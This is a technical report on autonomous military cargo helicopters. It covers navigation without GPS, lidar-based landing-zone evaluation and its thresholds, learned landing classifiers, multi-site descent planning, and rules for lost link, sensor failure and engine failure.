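Lidar and cameras can help correct the helicopter's position estimate. Software can compare each scan with the last one to estimate how far the helicopter has moved, or compare the ground below with a stored map or satellite image to find its position. Both methods need features to match, and open water, fresh snow, flat desert and thick dust offer few. These are also among the conditions in which the sensors perform worst.

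Losing satellite navigation affects some tasks more than others. To avoid a tree 200 m ahead, the helicopter needs only the tree's position relative to itself, which lidar measures directly. But it needs to know its own position on the Earth to find the platoon, stay out of a no-fly zone or use a stored terrain map.

A false satellite signal can be worse than none because nothing appears to have stopped working. If a spoofer shifts the calculated position slowly, the helicopter may fly towards the wrong valley while its display shows it on course. The software can detect a sudden jump quite easily by comparing the satellite position with the inertial unit's estimate, the height above the ground and the shape of the terrain, but a slow shift is harder to detect because it resembles ordinary inertial drift. Once the software rejects the signal, the helicopter has to follow its rules for a failed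 sensor.

Researchers have long recognised the need to fly without GPS. Defense Daily listed it among the long-term research aims for RASCAL, and Singh, Kaess and colleagues (2016), in *Perception for Safe Autonomous Helicopter Flight and Landing*, presented technology for it that they had applied to an unmanned helicopter prototype. More recent company statements mostly describe what the systems are meant to do. Honeywell (2025), a partner on the RUC-60, says the autonomy software allows safe flight without a crew or a continuous data link, and calls this critical where GPS and communications are unavailable. Near Earth Autonomy lists assured positioning and flight in poor visibility as parts of the aircraft's "target configuration". Neither statement includes a test result, such as how far the helicopter strayed after half an hour of flight under jamming.

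### Other aircraft

Near Earth's system should also detect other aircraft and manoeuvre around them without pilot input, according to FLYING's *Army Partners to Automate UH-60L Black Hawk*. FLYING noted that a UH-60L, the model Near Earth is converting, was involved in a fatal collision with a passenger jet in January 2025.

A helicopter can avoid hitting a hill by stopping, but an approaching aircraft may still hit a helicopter that has stopped. The distance to an approaching aircraft also shrinks much faster than the distance to terrain. If both aircraft are flying at 100 knots, the gap shrinks by 103 m every second, so a lidar with a range of 150 m gives about a second and a half of warning. If the other aircraft is a jet flying at 250 knots, 20 seconds of warning requires a detection range of about 3.6 km.

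An evidence grid is also poorly suited to tracking other aircraft. It relies on repeated returns from the same place to establish that something is there, and a moving aircraft leaves only a few returns in each cell. The software has to recognise those returns as one object, estimate its speed and direction, and predict where it will be. The other pilot may react too, and if both aircraft turn towards the same side, the manoeuvre can cause the collision it was meant to prevent. Right-of-way rules exist partly for that reason, and the software has to follow them as well as find clear airspace.

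Most warnings therefore have to come from longer-range sources. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, air traffic controllers can pass on what their radar shows, and a helicopter can carry its own radar. Some small aircraft do not carry broadcasting equipment, and military crews may switch it off near an enemy. The broadcasts also usually rely on satellite navigation, so jamming in the area can remove or corrupt them while also disrupting the helicopter's own positioning.

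Predictable flying reduces the risk to everyone nearby. Goerzen and colleagues found that when they specified a landing direction, their software could produce the standard rectangular circuit that pilots expect around an airfield.

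## How the aircraft chooses a landing zone

Once the helicopter has a map of the ground, its software has to find a place where it can fly in, stand and fly out. Mistakes in this step are a common cause of accidents even for human pilots. Scherer and colleagues cite a NASA study of American civil helicopter accidents from 1963 to 1997, in which collisions with objects, hard landings and roll-overs made up more than 36 percent of the total. The companies building today's aircraft describe their methods only in general terms, but the 2012 paper on the Unmanned Little Bird gives a complete algorithm, including its thresholds.

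The software starts from a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points the lidar measures. A fast, coarse test discards most of the map, and a slower test examines the rest in detail. The software returns a ranked list of touchdown points, each with a position, a heading, an approach path, an abort path and a ground route to the person or cargo the helicopter has come for.

### The coarse test

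The software divides the map into cells about 3 m across, roughly the size of the landing gear, and fits a plane to the points in each cell. The plane has the form z = Ax + By + C, where x and y give the horizontal position and z the height. The software picks A, B and C to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the plane. The slope is the arctangent of √(A² + B²).

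The software stores only a few running totals for each cell, so adding a new point takes the same short time however many came before. It can also add the totals of neighbouring cells to judge an area as large as the rotor disc, which is 8.3 m across on the Little Bird.

A cell passes if it meets five conditions:

- it contains at least 15 points
- the standard deviation of their heights is below 50 cm
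- the software managed to fit a plane
- the residual, which measures how far the points lie from the plane, is below 4
- the slope is below 5°

Suppose the ground rises evenly by 30 cm across a 3 m cell. The slope is arctan(0.30/3), or 5.7°, so the cell fails. A rise of 20 cm gives 3.8° and passes, and the cutoff is about 26 cm. The limit on height spread doesn't affect either result. On an even slope, the standard deviation of height is the rise divided by √12, or about 9 cm for a 30 cm rise, and it would reach the 50 cm limit only on a 30° slope. That limit is meant to catch large, abrupt changes in height, such as a wall or a tree.

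Scherer and colleagues give no unit for the residual, but their formula averages squared vertical distances, so the unit must be a squared length. If it were square metres, the test would never reject a cell that had passed the limit on height spread. Square centimetres seem more likely, but then the points could lie at most about 2 cm from the plane on average, and ordinary grass would often fail the test.

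The minimum of 15 points per cell is too low for the purpose the paper gives. Fifteen points provide the paper's stated spacing of one point every 20 cm only along one edge of the cell. Covering the whole cell at that spacing takes 225 points, and 15 points spread evenly over the cell would be about 77 cm apart. On the Little Bird's surveys, a cell directly below the helicopter would have received roughly 450 points, so the low minimum matters mainly at the edges of the scanned strip and behind objects that block the laser.

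Even with plenty of points, averaging can hide a small obstacle. A stump 30 cm square and 15 cm high covers 1 percent of a cell. It hardly tilts the fitted plane and adds only about 2 cm² to the residual, so the cell could still pass.

### Placing the skids

For each place that passes, the software joins the lidar points into a mesh of triangles and sets a model of the helicopter on it at eight headings. The mesh holds at most 200 points per cell, and the software randomly discards the rest to save memory. This could remove more than half the points directly below the Little Bird's survey path. If a thin stake had produced only one return, it would probably be missing from the mesh.

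In each heading, the software takes four steps:

1. It follows the line of each skid across the mesh and records the height of the ground beneath.
2. It divides each skid at the middle, where it assumes the centre of gravity lies, and finds the highest ground under the front half and under the rear half. The skid will rest on those two points.
3. It calculates the sideways tilt from the difference in height between the skids. It takes the nose-up or nose-down tilt from the lower skid, because more of the weight shifts onto it.
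4. It places a model of the helicopter's underside at that angle and measures the space between the body and the ground. If any part of the body would touch the terrain, such as the tail, the software rejects the position.

The researchers use a railway track to show why tilt and roughness aren't enough to judge a landing zone. If the helicopter lands with its skids at right angles to the rails, it hardly tilts, because the rails are level, and they are low enough for the ground to count as smooth. But most of each skid hangs in the air, and the helicopter's whole weight rests on the four small areas where the skids touch the rails.

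The software therefore also calculates the area of the gap between each skid and the ground, which is zero when the skid lies flat. If a skid rests across rails 15 cm high and about 1.4 m apart, the gap between the rails alone is about 0.2 m². This area counts towards a site's score, but the paper gives no limit above which the software rules a site out. So the software could still choose the railway if every other site scored worse, and it could not tell from the ground's shape whether a train was due.

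The skid test also assumes that the helicopter will land exactly where the model was placed. In flight tests, the Little Bird touched down within about 30 cm of its target, even in a crosswind. That is precise for a helicopter, but an error of that size is enough to put a skid on a stump that was just beside the model's skid. The software could allow for this by testing positions up to 30 cm away in every direction and accepting a touchdown point only if they all passed.

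### The way in, the way out and the walk

On a typical approach, the helicopter descends in a straight line at about 6°, stops in a hover a few metres up, turns to its landing heading and comes straight down. The software tries a fixed number of approach directions. It can favour an approach into the wind, which avoids a crosswind and lowers the helicopter's speed over the ground.

A shallow approach needs a lot of open space. A helicopter descending at 6° to a 3 m hover is only 20 m up when it is 160 m from the hover point. A 20 m tree closer than that blocks the approach from that side, even before the software adds a safety margin.

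The helicopter has to be close to the ground at the end of an approach, so the software can't enlarge every obstacle by a fixed margin as it does en route. Scherer and colleagues instead draw a second, shallower line below the approach path, and the space between the lines narrows towards the hover point. The software rejects the approach if terrain rises into this space, and for terrain below it adds a penalty that decreases exponentially with distance.

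The software also requires an abort path that turns no more than 45° from the direction of approach, so the helicopter can break off the approach at any height without a sharp turn.

Finally, the software searches for a ground route, working outward from the place the helicopter has come to serve to the touchdown point and penalizing rough ground and steps in height. Where lidar data is missing, the software treats the ground as probably passable on foot. Otherwise, one lost packet of data at a narrow gap could make every landing site beyond it appear unreachable. For the landing itself, missing data counts against a cell. The difference is reasonable, because a soldier who finds a ditch can walk around it, while a helicopter that lands in one may roll over.

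### How the score picks a winner

Several touchdown points may pass every test. The software ranks them by adding up seven factors, each multiplied by a weight:

- slope and roughness
- the gap under the skids
- the clearance under the body
- the distance to the nearest unsafe ground
- the distance to the person or cargo
- the cost of the approach and abort paths
- the cost of the ground route

The researchers set the weights by hand. Suppose the weights apply to only two factors, distance and slope. One site has a 4° slope and is 40 m from a wounded soldier, and another has a 1° slope and is 120 m away. If each metre adds 1 penalty point and each degree adds 10, the near site gets 80 points and the far one 130, so the helicopter chooses the near site. If each degree adds 40, the near site gets 200 and the far one 160, so it chooses the far site. With either weighting, a site right beside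 the soldier with a 6° slope is rejected before scoring because it exceeds the slope limit.

Scherer and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the weights on real terrain. Giving more weight to slope and roughness moved the chosen site away from the casualty to smoother ground, and giving more weight to distance moved it back, but the set of acceptable sites stayed the same. Badly chosen weights can therefore make the helicopter land at an inconvenient site, or even the worst acceptable one, but they can't make it accept ground that has failed a limit. So it would be safer to set a fixed limit for a hazard like the gap over the railway than to rely on the score.

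The team called the choice of weights an open problem and suggested that software might learn them from people's preferences. A medic carrying a stretcher would probably choose different weights from a pilot worried about the tail rotor.

### Eight landings in Arizona

The researchers first tried the coarse test and the skid test on data from a crewed helicopter that had scanned nine sites around Pittsburgh in eight hours of flying. At a wooded road junction, the coarse test passed only a small area, and the skid test rejected parts of it because the landing gear would not sit properly. At a coal power station, the software correctly rejected a parked car. The paper describes representative sites but gives no count of false acceptances or false rejections.

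The team then flew the Unmanned Little Bird at Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, where its task was to pick up a casualty. An operator supplied the search path, and the software started with only general coordinates for its goal, according to *First Results in Autonomous Landing and Obstacle Avoidance by a Full-Scale Helicopter* (Scherer, Chamberlain and Singh, 2012), which covers the same flights. The software therefore searched for a landing zone unaided, but within an area that people had picked. A test pilot and a flight test engineer were aboard to start and supervise each test.

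After the helicopter took off, people blocked the landing pads with crates, plastic cases and a cart, and on some runs they also cluttered the runway. The helicopter flew over the area at 40 knots and 150 feet, in crosswinds of about 15 knots, while the software evaluated landing sites twice a second. The software kept looking for a better site until the ground routes to the casualty stopped changing. The helicopter then turned back, descended to a hover about 3 m up, turned to the chosen heading and landed.

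The coarse test saved a great deal of computation. In five of the runs, the software made about 10.8 million coarse checks and 119,000 detailed ones, or about one detailed check for every 90 coarse ones. The processors ran at an average of 30 percent of capacity.

The team demonstrated eight landings, all successful, with different clutter and approach directions. When the runway was clear, the helicopter chose to land there because it was wide and open. The researchers then cluttered the runway but still expected the helicopter to land there, because a no-fly zone lay north of the casualty. Instead, the software found an approach that passed east of the no-fly zone and landed the helicopter closer to the casualty, on a site with less clearance.

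Nothing had malfunctioned. The site was acceptable, and under the weights the team had set, its short distance to the casualty outweighed its smaller clearance. But the people who wrote the software had failed to predict which of a handful of sites it would choose at an airfield they knew. Soldiers waiting in the dark, possibly on the landing site itself, would be less likely to guess where the helicopter would land.

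In later runs, the team increased the penalty for approaching over ground that the lidar had not scanned. With the runway cluttered, the helicopter now flew in over the scanned area, passed above the low obstacles and landed on a clear part of the runway farther from the casualty. A hill near the closer site had increased the penalty for approaching that site.

In these flights, the whole chain worked on a full-size helicopter, from the survey to the touchdown. The flights were a mild test of the terrain limits, because a runway is flat and firm and the team had chosen the obstacles. Eight landings are also too few to estimate how often rare errors occur.

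### What the shape of the ground leaves out

All the tests described so far measure shape, but two places with the same shape can differ greatly in safety. The table lists five cases that the 2012 software could misjudge.

| On the ground | Likely error | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Still water that reflects the laser | False acceptance | Camera, infrared or radar |
| Mud, or a roof too weak for the load | False acceptance | Camera to identify the surface, closer look |
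| Loose objects, such as a tarpaulin | False acceptance | Camera, denser scan during the descent |
| Grass and low plants | False rejection | Software trained to recognise plants |
| People or vehicles that arrive after the survey | False acceptance | Repeated scans until touchdown |

Several of the same researchers later worked on these problems at Near Earth Autonomy, the company converting the RUC-60. *On-board, computerized landing zone evaluation system for aircraft* (Chamberlain, Cover and colleagues, 2018) is a patent for a system that combines lidar with cameras and possibly radar. The patent contains no test results, and the RUC-60 may use a different system.

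In the patented system, the software labels each point on the map as landable or not, based on its colour, its infrared brightness and the points around it. It also treats an unexpected lack of lidar returns as a possible sign of water. Standing water is fairly easy to recognise from a distance, but the software may identify mud only when the helicopter is close.

Distance affects the search for small objects in the same way. For each part of the landing zone, the software records how good its data is and what size of object it would have detected so far. From far away, the data may be good enough to rule out trees in a clearing with high confidence, but not to show whether there are stumps. Keeping this record is better than assuming an area is clear because nothing was detected there, as the coarse test does when it accepts a cell with 15 points.

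A camera gives only indirect evidence of whether soil will hold a loaded helicopter, since a dry crust can cover soft mud. Scherer and colleagues assumed that ground with a good shape would bear the weight. A pilot can set the skids down gently and check whether they sink while the rotor still carries most of the weight. Software could try to do the same using the aircraft's attitude and height sensors, though neither the patent nor the 2012 paper describes this.

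The 2012 paper assumes that loose objects large enough to do damage should show up as roughness, and that smaller ones should be harmless. A tarpaulin lying flat on the grass fits neither assumption, because it has too little height to show up as roughness but can damage the rotor if the downwash lifts it.

People and vehicles are difficult to account for because they can move after the survey. The Little Bird surveyed the area, flew away, turned and came back, which left time for somebody to walk onto the touchdown point. The software described in the patent keeps scanning. It separates points above the ground from the ground, groups those points into objects and compares each scan with earlier ones. If an object keeps moving, the software predicts where it will go. The software can also rule out places where something has recently moved or soon will.

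In *Automatic landing on unprepared zone*, Anoufa, Garcia and colleagues recommend combining different types of sensor. Each sensor adds its own errors, so designers have to decide what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10 percent of hazards and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe sites, and that their errors are independent. If the software rejects a site when either sensor flags it, the pair misses only 1 percent of hazards but rejects 19 percent of safe sites. If it rejects a site only when both flag it, the pair misses 19 percent of hazards but rejects only 1 percent of safe sites. For cargo flights, the first rule is usually better, because rejecting a site often delays the delivery by only a few minutes, while accepting a hazard can destroy the helicopter. Rejecting a safe site is more serious if the platoon waiting for the cargo is out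 of ammunition and there is only one clearing.

### Learned classifiers

Low vegetation was an early reason to replace written rules with learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data. In *3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Landing Zone Detection from LiDAR*, Maturana and Scherer (2015) noted that rules based on simple shapes fail in low vegetation because they treat plants that a helicopter could land on like solid objects. The two researchers combined an evidence grid, like the one the Little Bird used in the air, with a neural network that learned which patterns of occupied cells indicated a hidden obstacle. On a mixture of real and artificial data, the combined system outperformed several alternatives, including one that used hand-designed measures of shape.

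Training a system to recognise safe landing zones takes many examples of both safe and dangerous ground, and landing on dangerous ground to collect examples would be unsafe. Researchers therefore often use artificial scenes. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) describes how the field moved from recognising painted H marks and barcodes to using neural networks. One network it describes was trained in a virtual world with randomly varied scenery so that it would cope better with real images. Some of these systems pair the network with a separate check for obstacles.

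*Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) describes a method that still fits a plane to the points and measures its slope and how far the points lie from it. The method treats these measurements as evidence for or against the site being safe, rather than applying a fixed limit. If the odds start out even and a reading is four times as likely on safe ground as on unsafe ground, the probability of safety becomes 80 percent. A second such reading raises it to 94 percent.

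Both that calculation and the method assume that the readings are independent, given the true state of the ground. This assumption fails badly over a pond. If still water reflects the laser like a level field, it may do so on every pass, and each pass would raise the software's confidence in the same mistake. A second reading is much more useful if it comes from a different sensor or angle.

Error rates for recent systems mostly come from small drones. In *NEUROSYMLAND*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses a single camera. A neural network labels surfaces and objects in the image, such as grass, water and people, and other software estimates how flat each region is and what lies near it. The system then applies fixed rules to identify hazardous regions. A language model helped write the rules and experts checked them, but the language model is not used in flight. Once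 a region has stayed free of hazards over several consecutive frames, the software ranks it by weighted factors, much as the Little Bird's software did.

The researchers compared one camera-based method with four others in 72 simulated scenes. They counted a choice as safe if the touchdown point fell inside an area that people had marked as safe.

| Method | Safe choice | Unsafe choice | No choice |
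|---|---|---|---|
| NEUROSYMLAND | 61 | 11 | 0 |
| PEACE | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| SegOpticalFlow | 53 | 10 | 9 |
| SafeUAV | 47 | 25 | 0 |
| LLMExplain | 37 | 35 | 0 |

Qian and colleagues rank the methods by the number of safe choices, which puts their own first. For a cargo helicopter, the number of unsafe choices, shown in the middle column, matters more. NEUROSYMLAND made an unsafe choice in 15 percent of the scenes. SegOpticalFlow did so in one fewer scene because it sometimes declined to choose, and when it succeeded, it typically kept farther from obstacles. A difference of one scene is too small to prove that SegOpticalFlow is safer, but the comparison shows that a success rate alone doesn't distinguish between choosing an unsafe landing zone and declining to choose.

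The weakest method in the table asked a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text, to choose the site. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) describes a drone that used this method for sudden landings. It reached a safe surface, always an open rooftop, in 15 of 20 runs. Of the other five, two ended on roofs crowded with ventilation equipment and two on highways. One of the highways was flat and had no visible traffic when the drone chose it, but a car could have arrived seconds later. The drone used Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model from 2024, so newer models may do considerably better.

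In the remaining run, the model kept rejecting safe sites until it reached its limit of ten rounds and the system forced a landing. Near the end, it mistook some pipes for birds and rejected a clear rooftop to protect them. Rejecting a safe site is usually less harmful than accepting an unsafe one, but an aircraft that rejects too many safe sites eventually has to land on whatever is left.

These figures do not transfer directly to a cargo helicopter, which carries better sensors and needs far more room, but they show that learned classifiers from 2025 and 2026 still make many more errors than anyone would accept from a helicopter landing beside soldiers. The more cautious approach among the systems described here lets the network flag additional problems with a site while keeping fixed limits on slope and clearance in force.

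### Why aeroplanes need a different search

A helicopter needs a clear patch somewhat larger than its rotor and can hover to check the site before landing, while an aeroplane needs a long strip with a clear approach and has to keep moving. *Free LSD* (Hinzmann, Stastny and colleagues, 2018) presents a camera-based landing-site search for small uncrewed aeroplanes that may have no wheels and land on their bellies.

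Grass is the preferred surface for these aeroplanes because it is less likely to damage the wings or fuselage. The software first looks for large areas of even appearance and classifies each as grass or something else. When it used colour alone, the classifier was wrong about 14 percent of the time. The team added measures of texture and combined the results from many frames to reduce the effect of any single wrong frame. In a partly artificial test scene, the software's final certainty was more than 95 percent for each of its three best fields.

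The software then builds a three-dimensional model of the best fields and marks every cell that is too steep or too rough. It looks for the point farthest from any marked cell and checks whether the aeroplane can reach it. In the test scene, the software rejected some points that had plenty of clear ground around them because a house stood in the approach path.

Wind changes how much space the aeroplane needs to land. The team's example aeroplane flies at 13 m/s and descends at 4° from a height of 12 m. Their formula gives a final descent about 172 m long in still air. A headwind of 5.5 m/s, which the team measured on a flight in Brazil, shortens this to about 109 m, allowing for some error in the wind direction. But the same wind roughly doubles the radius of the circle in which the aeroplane loses height before the final descent, from about 88 m to 179 m. The software therefore has to check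 the strip and a large area around it.

Hinzmann and colleagues tested the search on artificial scenes and on recordings from real flights, so no aeroplane landed on a site that the software had chosen. They allowed for a touchdown error of 10 m, compared with about 30 cm for the Little Bird. An aeroplane therefore needs a much wider margin around obstacles, which rules out many clearings that a helicopter could use.

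### Keeping several sites within reach

Small obstacles become visible only when the aircraft is close, so the software may have to reject its chosen site during the descent. *Robust Autonomous Landing of UAV in Non-Cooperative Environments* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a 9.5 kg drone whose software had to confirm a site in five consecutive camera frames before the drone moved towards it. Before landing, the lidar scanned the site again at full density to look for stones and kerbs. If no site passed within about five seconds, the drone flew on and kept searching.

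The drone also checked its own distance estimates using two side-by-side cameras. The software combined the left camera's image with the distance estimates to predict the right camera's image. A poor match meant the estimates were wrong, so the software waited for more lidar data. On average, it needed 0.06 seconds of lidar data in familiar places and 0.7 seconds in unfamiliar ones. The researchers report successful landings in a variety of places but give no failure rate.

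If the aircraft finds a stump on its second look at a site, it needs another place to land. The system in the Near Earth patent starts with several sites spread across the landing zone. Later in the descent, it concentrates the sensors on the chosen site and its surroundings, so that the helicopter can shift a short distance if a small obstacle appears. It leaves out sites that the helicopter can no longer easily reach, such as those behind it.

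*HALO* (Hayner, Buckner and colleagues, 2023) plans the whole descent around this problem. The software maps slopes from lidar data and runs the map through a neural network 30 times, each time with different parts of the network switched off at random. Where the 30 answers disagree too much, it treats the ground as unsafe. It then examines the promising areas more closely, rejects anything steeper than 8° and marks candidate sites by fitting the largest possible circles into the remaining safe ground.

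The software keeps between three and seven sites available. It plans a path that keeps all of them within reach for as long as possible, with branch points where the aircraft has to give up one site to keep the others. As the aircraft descends and the lidar detects more rocks, the circles shrink, and the software drops any that become too small. If fewer than three sites remain, it looks for new ones. Below 65 m, it commits to the best site left.

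In the team's simulated comparison, a 1 kg drone started at 150 m, and every site had a 1 percent chance of becoming unusable each half second. At its top descent speed of 5 m/s, the drone needs at least 30 seconds, or 60 half seconds, to land. A single site chosen at the start would have about a 55 percent chance (0.99⁶⁰) of staying usable that long. An older method that planned for several sites once, without looking for replacements, landed successfully in 72.41 percent of runs. HALO succeeded in 85.56 percent and used slightly less thrust.

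Hayner and colleagues report 100 trials, but neither percentage is a whole number, as it would be if every trial counted. The percentages would fit 63 of 87 runs and 77 of 90, so the team may have left some runs out. The simulation also treated failures at different sites as independent. Around a real helicopter, one cloud of dust can hide every site at once, and if one part of a field is soft, the rest probably is too.

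A loaded Black Hawk also can't change direction as quickly as a 1 kg drone, so its sites would have to be closer together or it would have to commit earlier. The 65 m limit is already higher than the 46 m from which the Little Bird made its surveys. Many small obstacles would come into view only after the helicopter had committed to a site, when its only remaining option might be the abort path.

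## What the aircraft does when something fails

An abort path helps only if the engine is running, the sensors are working and the helicopter has enough fuel to go somewhere else. A crew that loses one of these can improvise, but a helicopter with nobody aboard can only follow prewritten rules. Each rule pairs an action with a trigger that the aircraft must be able to measure.

Designers need rules for at least five failures: lost link, loss of satellite position, a blind or faulty sensor, engine failure, and a landing zone that turns out to be blocked. In most of these cases the helicopter has four basic choices, and each is wrong in some situations.

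| Action | When it makes sense | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The remote supervisor has approved the landing and the aircraft is healthy | Enemy troops have reached the landing zone and the supervisor can no longer cancel |
| Return | The helicopter has enough fuel and a clear route | There is a strong headwind on the way back, or people are still unloading |
| Hover | The problem should clear within a minute or two | Fuel is low, dust is rising, or the load is too heavy for the available power |
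| Land at once | The gearbox is losing oil or the cargo is on fire | The ground below is forest, water, a town or enemy territory |

Suppose a helicopter cruises at 100 knots, has fuel for 140 minutes, and is flying to a platoon 100 nautical miles away. With a 20-knot tailwind it arrives in 50 minutes, but the flight home against the same wind takes 75, which leaves 15 minutes in reserve. Hovering for ten minutes to wait for instructions would probably leave less than five, because hovering usually burns more fuel per minute than cruising.

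### Lost link

The ground station sends messages at short intervals. When they stop, the aircraft's software starts a timer, and it treats the link as lost once the timer reaches a set limit. A two-second limit can trigger the lost-link response when a ridge briefly blocks the signal, while a two-minute limit lets a helicopter at 100 knots fly more than three nautical miles before it reacts.

Aircraft that fly low routinely lose their radio link. Direct links use signals that travel in nearly straight lines, so over flat ground their range in nautical miles is about 1.23 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in feet. A helicopter at 300 feet loses contact with a 50-foot mast at about 30 nautical miles. To stay in contact with a base forty miles (35 nautical miles) away, it has to fly above roughly 460 feet, or higher if there are hills in the way. When it descends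 to 50 feet to reach the platoon, the range drops to 17 nautical miles, so a direct link fails during the approach, when a remote supervisor could be most useful. A satellite or another aircraft can relay the signal, but that adds equipment that can fail.

According to *How Kaman's unmanned K-Max helicopter is getting smarter* (Head, 2020), the first unmanned K-MAX helicopters flew themselves between GPS waypoints, but remote pilots took control near the drop-off point or landing zone. The helicopters therefore relied on the link to those pilots at that stage. Athlon Outdoors, however, described the system as autonomous for an entire mission, so the helicopter could presumably finish a delivery without remote pilots.

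A K-MAX helicopter crashed in June 2013 even though its remote pilots had a link to it. Head, citing the Washington Post, writes that the load began to swing after the helicopter approached with an unexpected tailwind, and the pilots did not react quickly enough. The aircraft itself must respond to a swinging load, as it must to a failing engine.

A sensible lost-link rule depends on the stage of flight. En route, the helicopter might climb to regain the signal, wait at a planned point until it reaches a fuel limit, and then return. On approach, it might land if a person had already approved the site and its sensors still showed the site was clear, or follow the abort path if not. After touchdown, it should stay where it is until someone beside it permits it to leave, because a blanket rule to return home could make it take off while Marines were unloading it.

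The helicopter has no good option if the link fails when it has too little fuel to return and nobody has approved another place to land. Planners can prevent this by choosing alternate landing sites before departure and by setting a point beyond which the helicopter continues only if it can reach one of them.

### Losing position or a sensor

The helicopter can respond to missing satellite signals immediately, and to false ones once its software rejects them. In both cases, it can keep avoiding obstacles, but choosing a destination gets harder with every minute.

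After a failure, the helicopter may be unable to find its way back to base. If its gyroscopes were as poor as the limit given for the Little Bird's, and it had no correction from lidar, cameras or a stored map, its position error would reach about 17 km after ten minutes. Landing early at a nearby alternate site would then be safer than a long flight home. The helicopter could also land on ground it had just mapped, but it might be in the wrong clearing and deliver ammunition to the wrong people. Over open water or in thick cloud, with nothing to correct the error, it may have nowhere safe to land.

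The software can easily detect a sensor that stops sending data, but it may miss plausible but wrong measurements unless it compares them with another source. If the main lidar fails and a camera can measure obstacles only 60 m ahead, the helicopter has to fly slowly enough to stop within that distance. With a delay of 1 second and braking at 2 m/s², as in the earlier table of stopping distances, its maximum speed is about 26 knots. A flight home over 100 nautical miles would then take nearly four hours, longer than the fuel is likely to last. The helicopter could instead climb above every obstacle on the stored map and fly home at normal speed, but an enemy could detect it more easily at that height.

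Dust near the ground leaves much less time to respond. If a cloud hides the landing zone when the helicopter is 3 m up, hovering stirs up more dust. Descending at 1 m/s, the helicopter would touch down in three seconds on ground it had just mapped, but a person walking at a normal pace covers about 4 m in that time. Climbing away is safer for anybody underneath, provided the helicopter mapped its abort path before the dust rose and has enough power to follow it.

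### Engine failure

A helicopter without engine power can land by autorotation. The pilot or software quickly lowers the collective, the control that changes the angle of all the main rotor blades together, so that air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. The helicopter glides down steeply. Near the ground it raises its nose to slow down, a manoeuvre called the flare, and then uses the energy left in the rotor to cushion the touchdown, which it can attempt only once.

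The helicopter responds when engine power and rotor speed fall. A delay of even a second or two can let the rotor slow too far to recover. The table shows how much time and distance remain if the helicopter descends at 1,800 feet a minute (30 feet a second) with a forward airspeed of 80 knots.

| Height above ground | Time to the ground | Distance in still air | Distance into a 20-knot headwind |
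|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ft | 10 s | 410 m | 310 m |
| 1,000 ft | 33 s | 1,370 m | 1,030 m |
| 3,000 ft | 100 s | 4,120 m | 3,090 m |

Both speeds are assumed, not measured on these aircraft. Real values change with weight, air density, airspeed and rotor speed. At a descent rate of 2,400 feet a minute, the ten seconds would shrink to seven and a half. The table also leaves out the time to enter the glide and the loss of speed in the flare. *Rapid Method for Computing Reachable Landing Distances in Helicopter Autorotative Descent* (Eberle, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) lists uncertainty about glide performance, along with workload and poor visibility, among the things that make it hard for pilots to choose a landing site.

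From 300 feet, the helicopter can reach only ground roughly ahead of it, because a quarter turn at 80 knots and 30 degrees of bank takes about 11 seconds and banking steepens the descent.

The software also cannot wait for the failure before it looks for a site. From 300 feet, a lidar with the Little Bird's 150 m range reaches the ground at most about 120 m ahead, while the helicopter would glide to a touchdown some 400 m ahead. The lidar would first reach that spot about three and a half seconds before touchdown. A helicopter with such a sensor therefore needs a site chosen from a stored map or an earlier survey. It also has to keep replacing that site, because at 80 knots it flies past a field 400 m ahead in ten seconds. A longer-range lidar would help, but it would still measure distant ground at a shallow angle.

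If a helicopter's engine fails at certain combinations of height and speed, it cannot land safely even over a perfect field. *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions* (2020) describes a way to calculate these combinations. The method starts with the conditions that make a touchdown safe, such as a low rate of descent, and works backwards to find every flight condition from which some sequence of control movements can reach them. Every other condition is unsafe if the engine fails. Traditional methods do this on a grid, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so researchers look for shortcuts. With 100 grid values per variable, four variables give 100 million combinations and six give a trillion.

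Hovering well above the ground is one of the risky conditions for an engine failure, because the helicopter has no forward speed to use in the flare and little height in which to gain any. A helicopter that hovers at 60 feet to examine a clearing with its sensors is less likely to land on a stump, but it is in a poor position to land safely if the engine stops.

Researchers have automated several parts of emergency landing. The planner in *Autonomous Emergency Landing of a Helicopter* (Choudhury, Scherer and Singh, 2013) finds several alternative routes after a failure. In more than 4,500 simulated trials in mountainous terrain, it gave the pilot 280 percent more options than a standard planner and was 67 percent faster on average. It was designed for a pilot to choose among the routes, whereas an uncrewed helicopter has to choose one itself. *Autonomous Emergency Landing Maneuver Of Unmanned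 Rotorcraft For Engine Inoperative Conditions* presents a method that reduces calculation during the emergency by computing entries and flares in advance. It stores them in a library and joins a suitable pair with a smooth descent.

The American company Skyryse has flown an automated autorotation from altitude to the ground in a Robinson R66, Warwick reports in *Skyryse Demonstrates Automated Helicopter Autorotation*. The Marine Corps' Turbinetruck is based on the same helicopter but uses Sikorsky's software. Skyryse's flight is good evidence that a computer can handle the controls without engine power. Because it took place at a test site, it is much weaker evidence that a computer can find a field in time.

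Shephard Media's *K-MAX autonomy developments leave important question unanswered* identified the choice of landing site after an engine failure as the open question for the unmanned K-MAX, which has one engine. A human pilot would lower the collective, drop the load and look for somewhere nearby to land. Software can easily release a load from a hook, though it should first check that nobody is underneath. A helicopter with cargo in its cabin has to land with the full weight.

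The two aircraft in the Marine Corps' MARV-EL programme, the Bell 505 and the Turbinetruck, also have one engine each. The Black Hawk, the AW139 and the MQ-72C have two. If one engine fails, the other may provide enough power to keep flying, but not always enough to hover with a heavy load on a hot day. Company announcements about these conversions focus on routes, obstacles and normal landings. They give no test results for an engine failure over unprepared ground.

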